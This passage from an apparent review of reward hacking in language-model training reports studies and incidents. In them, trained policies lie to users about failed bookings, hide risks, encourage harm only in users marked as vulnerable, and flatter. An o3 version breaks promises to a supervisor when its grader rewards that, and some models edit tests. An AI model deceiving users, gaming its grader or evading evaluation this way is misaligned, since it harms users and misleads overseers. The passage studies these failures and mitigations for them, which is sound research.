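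The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 over several rounds. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the latest policy and gave some of its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training method was related to direct preference optimisation but could learn from ratings of single replies. The original model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations.

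In one setting, the policy's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of their trip. In another, users asked for advice about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time. The policy learned to leave out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings afterwards. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

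The therapy setting tested whether the policy would treat users differently. Users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The text introducing each user described those who did as easily convinced or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect also appeared when these users were described in ways that didn't plainly mark them as gullible.

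The rarity of users who like being encouraged to do harm offers so little protection because the policy chooses its reply separately for each prompt. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would please 2% of users and displease the rest. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can earn a high reward from both. Having few such users means the policy learns the pattern more slowly, but it doesn't reduce the reward for encouraging harm when one of them appears.

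Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. When 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained policy scored about the same as the original Llama model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. These tests contain no cue that identifies a vulnerable user, so they don't trigger the harmful replies. A tester who reads 100 ordinary conversations might see two bad ones, and one who uses only invented users without personal details might see none.

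When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason privately before replying, its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user that was absent from the reply. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers had not used such reasoning in training, so the reward had not acted on it directly, but it may still not reflect how the model chose its replies.

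The results depend heavily on the simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad advice, and they call the setting with drugs and other risky steps unrealistic. They did not instruct the policy to look for vulnerable users, so it learned the targeting in training. The experiments therefore show that a policy can find and exploit a small group of users if one exists and rewards harmful replies, but not how large such a group is among real users.

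### Whether a policy can represent its grader

A policy can exploit its judges without representing them, just as bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug without representing it. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, and it might learn to infer what its grader rewards. A grader is anything that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. A policy that acted on a representation of its grader could adapt immediately when the grader changed.

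In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately taught a language model beliefs about what reward models score highly, and the model then acted on them. This shows that a language model can turn information about reward models into behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces the same tendency.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for reward-seeking in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. All four came from a real training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, without safety training.

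The researchers trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, which described the preferences of a grader and of another party. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences. Simply telling a model what its grader wants would have been a poor test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that.

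They made two copies of each version. In one, the documents claimed that the grader rewarded a feature f and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite.

The experiment includes a second party to rule out an innocent explanation for a model adopting the grader's preference. In earlier experiments, documents about only one party's wishes had led models to infer that others wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

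The first tests used coding style choices with no better option, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how much o3 favoured one over the other changed much less during training. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

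Højmark and colleagues then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

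In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, but the late version usually followed the grader. It had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so they did not originally cause its dishonesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

This is the best evidence here that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. But it comes from a single run, and the grader in the documents was an automatic scorer of code, not a reward model trained on human comparisons. The same tendency may or may not develop when rewards come from human judgements. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although differences between the documents can't easily explain why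 the effect grew from the early version to the late one.

To check the measure, the researchers also applied it to models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

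Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding problems by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing tests.

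Models sometimes write about their graders without any such documents. In one case, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from two versions of o3, but their tests were designed to bring out this behaviour, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. Such reasoning often doesn't match what the model then does, so the researchers preferred to change the model's beliefs and watch its behaviour.

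Better grading alone may not fix a policy that seeks its grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog (2026), argues that even with a perfect grader, such a policy could behave badly where it believes nobody is grading. During training, it would look the same as a policy that did the right thing for its own sake, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other.

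### Better-informed judges

These failures may come from poor judging, and judges with more time, more information or help from AI might prevent them. Several results support this. The white lines were enough to stop the fake grasp. In the programming experiments, a reward that used all the tests instead of the two easiest produced a policy that was more often correct and less misleading. In the software example, a judge who could see every suppressed error would have no reason to prefer the assistant that hid them.

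More time alone may not be enough. One of the reward models for the questions had learned from judges without a time limit, yet the policy trained against it raised the false-positive rate by 24 points, about as much as the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes. (The people who judged the final answers did have a time limit, so people with more time might have caught more of the errors.)

When judges can't see everything, developers can try to account for what they miss. Lang and colleagues did this in four small experiments by giving the learning algorithm the simulated judge's exact beliefs. The algorithm found the best behaviour in three experiments, though the researchers put one of these successes down to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. But in the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers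 can't learn from the judge's choices how much the judge would object to the suppression. Real judges' beliefs are also unknown and differ from person to person.

AI assistance has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen the simulated conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

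Even when a filter catches most lies, deception can still earn more approval than honesty. Suppose that after a failed booking, admitting the error earns a thumbs-up 10% of the time, a false confirmation 80%, and steering the user away 40%. A filter that catches 95% of the lies and 20% of the steering reduces their success rates to 4% and 32%. Lying now earns a thumbs-up less often than honesty, but steering still earns one more than three times as often. The filter would have to catch more than 75% of the steering to make honesty the best choice. A high average detection rate can therefore be misleading, because the outcome depends on how well the filter detects the most rewarding deception that remains.

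Tools that examine a model's internal activations may also work better on deception that researchers planted than on deception that arose in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them in response to a trigger. The detector did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained policy. They tested only one kind of detector, but the result suggests that success on planted deception is weak evidence of success on deception that arises in training.

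Other proposals give judges an AI system that criticises an answer, writes tests for a program, divides a task into smaller parts or debates another system. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. A test on a fixed set of answers would also be too easy, because the policy that produced them had no chance to adapt to the assisted judges. Researchers would need to train a policy on the assisted judges' decisions, then give independent experts plenty of time to check whether the answers the judges approve are still correct.

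## Two reward failures in ChatGPT

OpenAI has documented two reward failures that reached the public. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025, several newer models began often mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI traced both behaviours to its reward signals, though it was more certain about the second.

### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

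OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

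### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, to test maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

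OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave different versions of ChatGPT to different groups of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its replies are any better, because the test measures the same kind of user judgement that the reward was based on.

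The A/B test also helped to choose the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users in the A/B test preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. User approval therefore influenced the result twice, first as a reward in training and then in a small best-of-n selection among finished models.

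OpenAI says that some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release felt this model's behaviour was slightly off, but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy because some were more concerned about tone and style. But the newspaper reports that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, the company put the users' response ahead of the testers' doubts, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

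The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. On Sunday night, after seeing complaints and usage data, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Adding one signal to a weighted sum

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but a made-up example shows how a few modest changes can tip the balance. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while a reward based on user ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the new signal has weight w and the primary one has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

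(1 − w) · 1 − w · 2 = 1 − 3w.

The flattering reply wins once w exceeds one third. With w at about 0.13, the candid reply still leads by 0.6. Now suppose that two other changes, perhaps to memory or training data, each have an effect equivalent to taking another 0.4 off that lead. Suppose also that the starting policy gives both replies equal chances and that the KL penalty has a weight of 1/4, which is β = 4 in the earlier formula for the ideal policy. That policy then favours the candid reply by odds of e^(4 × its lead) to 1:

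| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% |
| One | 0.6 | 8% |
| Two | 0.2 | 31% |
| All three | −0.2 | 69% |

A team that tested each change alone would see flattery rise from 2% to 8% and might well accept that in return for other improvements. OpenAI similarly described changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. A weight that is safe in one mix of signals can therefore be unsafe in another, so developers need to test the final combination. A signal's influence also depends on the spread of its scores, and doubling that spread has the same effect as doubling the signal's weight.

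### What remains uncertain about GPT-4o

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which it had published a few days before, gave a simpler explanation: OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. That post also said the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, while the later one described an additional reward signal based on them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. He also suspected that the memory feature had contributed. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

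Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also found that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. So the primary reward can't have been fully preventing sycophancy, and the April changes probably made an existing problem worse.

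The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April reward, because HH was the default for only a few days.

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Commercial pressure to please users continued. When the raters are also the customers, correcting for their labelling errors can make them less happy with the product. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and many complained that it was cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users and promised in October that a new version would behave more like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of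 ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Where the goblins came from

The second failure was much less harmful, and OpenAI's evidence about its cause is better. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company didn't find especially alarming.

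The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy added a prompt that called for playful language and enthusiasm for science. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

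The prompt itself and the interests of people who choose such a personality could each explain part of that difference, so OpenAI looked at training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

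This comparison is more informative than the usage figures because it holds the task constant. But OpenAI gave neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The reported 76.2% could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 762 out of 1,000. Even with only 21 datasets, a reward with no bias toward creatures would produce a result at least this high only about 1.3% of the time, if the datasets were independent. The bias is therefore probably real, but its strength is unknown.

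### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and their use grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

One plausible explanation is that the same network weights produce the answers in both conditions. Suppose that training under the Nerdy prompt adds 1.1 to the logit of "goblin", and that the change carries over fully to other prompts. This roughly triples the word's probability where it is rare. If it had appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, it would now appear in nearly 3% and 0.03%. The effect of a reward applied in one condition therefore stays there only if the network learns to treat the conditions differently. The Nerdy reward did not train it to do so, and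 some other signal would have had to penalise creatures in ordinary answers.

Reused outputs gave the creature words a second way to spread. Some of OpenAI's examples for supervised fine-tuning are answers written by existing models. Once the reward had made creature words more common in model answers, more of them could end up in these examples, and a model trained to imitate the examples would use the words even more readily. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

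OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, so the increase could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both.

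Employees noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, though retraining would have been the more thorough fix. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that the first users to notice ran the model through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, and that one said the model kept calling software bugs gremlins. *Wired* revealed the hidden instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

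### Labelling error and modelling error

The GPT-4o failure looks mainly like labelling error. Users gave a thumbs-up to replies that OpenAI didn't want, much as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that took their side. Predicting those ratings more accurately would not have helped. OpenAI also made a mistake in how it combined the signals, which is neither a labelling nor a modelling error.

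The creature words look more like modelling error, because OpenAI wanted a playful style and the reward gave extra credit for one superficial sign of it. This classification is less certain because OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't confirm this. If people rated the answers and liked the goblins, part of the problem was labelling error.

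Both failures also have a cause that neither category captures well. A reward that scores each answer separately can't detect repetition across answers, even if every score is accurate. A single "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI concedes, and praise for one business idea may be deserved, but the same metaphor or praise becomes a problem when it appears in answer after answer. This limitation may be why people noticed both problems while the usual metrics looked normal.

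### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI is the main source for both cases, and it published neither the reward models nor results from retraining a model with and without the suspect signal. The newspaper's interviews support the outline of the GPT-4o case, but they also rely on employees' recollections. Bogdanovici notes in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals for the creature words. OpenAI also didn't estimate how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward or the fine-tuning data. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which step had worked.

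*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more decisive test on a smaller scale. A judge model had a persona with a particular preference, and the policy trained on its scores picked up that preference. The researchers then separated the part of the reward that different judges shared from the part on which they differed. The second part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but when they removed it, the policy no longer acquired the preference, though it still learned the required format. This happened in both settings they tested. The result shows that a small bias in a reward can pass on a trait, but not that this happened with the goblins.

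OpenAI's tracking of both conditions supports the claim that a narrow reward can change behaviour where it was never meant to apply. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* calls the episode the cleanest evidence of this so far, which is too strong without a controlled retraining. Its more useful point is that OpenAI could trace this habit because anyone can search for the word "goblin", while a shift in how often a model uses a tool, or how confident it sounds, would be much harder to spot. The essay infers that undetected cases are probably far more common, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

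### Disclosures by other developers

xAI published figures in November 2025 that resemble the GPT-4o case. For its chatbot Grok 4.1, it used reasoning models as reward models to improve style, personality and helpfulness, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model's replies beat those of its predecessor 64.78% of the time. But sycophancy also increased, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025):

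| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy test gives the model a question and a wrong answer suggested by the user. The dishonesty test checks whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Grok 4.1 has higher rates of both sycophancy and dishonesty than Grok 4, although xAI says it successfully trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and less sycophantic. The training may still have lowered both rates compared with a Grok 4.1 that didn't receive it. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests a link with the model's greater empathy. xAI gives no cause, so it isn't clear from the figures whether the new reward models were responsible.

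The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed a case that involves a reward model more directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited a helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning.

Anthropic has disclosed a different kind of training fault, which Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. A technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the reasoning that Anthropic's Mythos model wrote before answering. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour.

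## Ways to limit exploitation during training

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins only after several models had picked up the habit. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent or detect such exploitation during training. Developers can limit how strongly they optimise the policy for the score, combine several reward models, collect new comparisons, correct the reward model, or look for signs of exploitation in the networks' activations.

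Only some of these remedies have been used with large models and human judges. Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty when training a policy with 175 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic repeatedly collected new comparisons for models with up to 52 billion parameters. People judged the results in both projects. The other experiments described here used policies with at most 9 billion parameters, and the judges were mostly language models or gold reward models.

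### Limiting the optimisation

A KL penalty adds little computation, because it needs only the starting policy's probabilities for answers the new policy has already generated. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which a language model rated its answer above the starting policy's. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate.

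The penalty also holds back useful changes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several remedies on the same tasks. In one, they checked how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 67.6% of the time after ordinary PPO and 53.8% of the time with a KL penalty, but its helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 70.1. A KL penalty can't tell a better answer from an exploit if both are equally far from what the starting policy would write. (Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping, and a sufficiently heavy-tailed error can defeat it altogether.)

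Early stopping requires no change to the training algorithm. Developers save the policy at intervals and keep the version from before true quality began to fall. Finding that point requires human comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes warning signs that take less effort to check. In one line of work, the activations in the policy's last layer became much smaller than the starting policy's as exploitation set in. Developers can monitor this during ordinary training with almost no extra work, but the same sign may not appear with new exploits.

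A third option is to change the reward before the policy receives it. Fu and colleagues propose *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting policy to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the new answer to the old one. If the old answer scores 0, raising the new answer's score from 0 to 2 increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02. The policy therefore has little to gain from extreme scores, which are more likely to be errors.

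PAR doesn't change the order of the answers to a prompt, so an overrated answer keeps its rank. In the earlier example, the good answer A scored 1, the mediocre answer B scored 0, and the bad but rare answer C scored 2. With a reference score of 0.5, the three rewards become 0.62, 0.38 and 0.82. At β = 4, PAR cuts C's share after training from 69% to 6% and raises mean true quality from −1.06 to 0.56. But C still has the highest reward and overtakes A once β exceeds about 16, compared with 3.2 without PAR. The highest mean true quality at any β rises only from 0.53 to 0.56. In this example, reshaping mainly gives developers a wider range of β in which to stop before C overtakes A.

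The experiments fit that pattern. Fu and colleagues trained policies for one pass through about 33,000 prompts and tested the final versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chatbot prompts, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Reward given to the policy | Win rate against the starting policy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
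| Score in standard deviations from its running mean | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling was tied to the running mean score. As exploitation raised the mean, the ceiling rose too. A fixed ceiling helped in a separate test.

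The table compares policies at the end of training, so the near-zero win rates partly reflect a failure to stop earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version saved during a run. But PAR keeps the win rate high for longer, and the reward curve levels off during this period, which gives developers a readily available signal to stop.

Some of PAR's benefit may come from stabilising training rather than limiting exploitation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make it unstable. The win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the original score fell to zero, but the proxy reward collapsed too, so the policy was no longer exploiting the reward model. PAR helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with or without PAR.

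Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from a run with PAR. They preferred the trained policy's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the language model used to judge that run. This supports the automatic verdicts on PAR, but they didn't check the runs that had collapsed.

Developers can also add terms to the reward, such as a penalty for length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added term gives the policy something else to exploit. For instance, a policy might avoid a length penalty by leaving out its reasons. PAR is less exposed to this problem because it only rescales an existing score.

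### Using several reward models

An answer that exploits one reward model's mistake may not fool another. Developers can therefore train several reward models, with different random starting values or different samples of the data, and combine their scores. Suppose three models score a sound answer and a padded, incorrect one, and only the first has learned to reward padding:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
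|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Padded answer | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

Averaging the scores reduces the first model's error but leaves the padded answer ahead. Taking the lowest score puts the sound answer first, because two of the models give the padded one a low score. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement has the same effect. The last two methods can also count against an unusual but excellent answer if some of the models score it too low.

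*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models with a large gold model in place of people, following the design of Gao and colleagues. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation, though *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes the gains from plain averaging as limited. Larger reward models also resist exploitation better, but developers usually build reward models on existing pretrained models and can't always get a larger one.

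In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, averaging several reward models reduced the Llama model's rate of giving in to users from 67.6% to 49.8%. But the model's helpfulness score fell to 66.9, a larger drop than under the KL penalty. Each reward model in an ensemble must also score every answer, so scoring with five models takes about five times as much computation as with one.

*WARM*, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2024, avoids running several reward models by averaging their weights instead of their scores. The result is one network that takes no more computation to run than a single reward model, although developers still have to train all the models. Fu and colleagues averaged five reward models that differed in random seed and learning rate. The resulting policy had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 0.1% for one trained on a single model's original score. But one network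 returns only one score, so developers can't take the lowest of several scores or penalise disagreement between models. If weight averaging acted exactly like score averaging, the padded answer in the example would still win.

All these methods rely on the models making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) argues that reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. If all three models in the example had learned to reward padding and scored the padded answer at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6, that answer would win under every rule, and the penalty for disagreement would be close to zero.

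The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each of k reward models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Averaging the scores of five reward models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 16%, and even an unlimited number of models would remove no more than 20%. A penalty for disagreement between the models misses the part of the error they share, because that part doesn't make their scores differ.

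Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from their base models, which makes this objection more serious. Developers could build an ensemble on several different base models, but they couldn't average the weights, since that requires networks with the same structure and, in practice, the same pretrained starting point. Reward models built on different base models would also still share any error that comes from the comparisons, such as the raters' taste for flattery.

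### Collecting fresh comparisons

Repeated relabelling can correct exploits as they spread by refitting the reward model to new comparisons of the current policy's answers. In the example with answers A, B and C, the original data would contain few comparisons that include C. Once training has made C common, many of the new comparisons will include it, and the reward model can learn that people dislike it.

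In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained language models in repeated rounds, collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model each time, because their reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had seen few examples. This procedure is now common in industry, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which tested it systematically on a small scale.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model chose between the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

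Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest comparisons or drawing a fixed number from every round. But keeping all the comparisons gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Since Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, some of the advantage may have come from more data rather than fresher data.

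The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Returning to the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice because it discarded any exploits the policy had learned, but it also discarded useful progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

For most versions, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show whether the overoptimisation would eventually disappear with more rounds.

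The main drawback is the need for more human judgements, which experiments with a gold model avoid. Keeping all the data also means that training the reward models takes more compute, because over four rounds they process ten batches of comparisons instead of four. Fresh comparisons also don't correct the raters' own errors.

### Repairing the reward model

When developers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can add comparisons in which the answer with that feature loses. Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 comparisons. If developers add 40 pairs in which a concise answer beats a padded version of itself, the longer answer wins 70 of 140, so length alone no longer predicts the winner. Software can produce such pairs by padding an answer or turning its paragraphs into a list. These pairs don't require new human judgements if the developers are sure the change doesn't improve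 the answer.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model, as Singhal and colleagues found with one dataset. Developers can also overcorrect, and they have to know about a feature before they can write counterexamples to it, yet few would have anticipated a feature such as mentions of goblins.

Another method, *ODIN*, trains a reward model with two outputs on the same network, one that follows length and one trained to be independent of it. Developers then use only the second to train the policy. Two groups that had not developed ODIN got very different results with it. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, it reduced the average length of the Llama model's summaries from 341 to 192 tokens and slightly improved their match to reference summaries. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the policy's answers became about four times as long as the starting policy's, and its win rate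 fell to 0%. The groups used different data and models, so the method's success seems to depend on details of the setting.

Adversarial training is an automatic way to search for unknown weaknesses in a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2025, which appears as Adv-RM in Beigi and colleagues' comparison. A second policy generates outputs that one reward model scores highly and another doesn't. Developers add these outputs to the training data as bad answers, refit the reward model, and train the main policy against the improved version.

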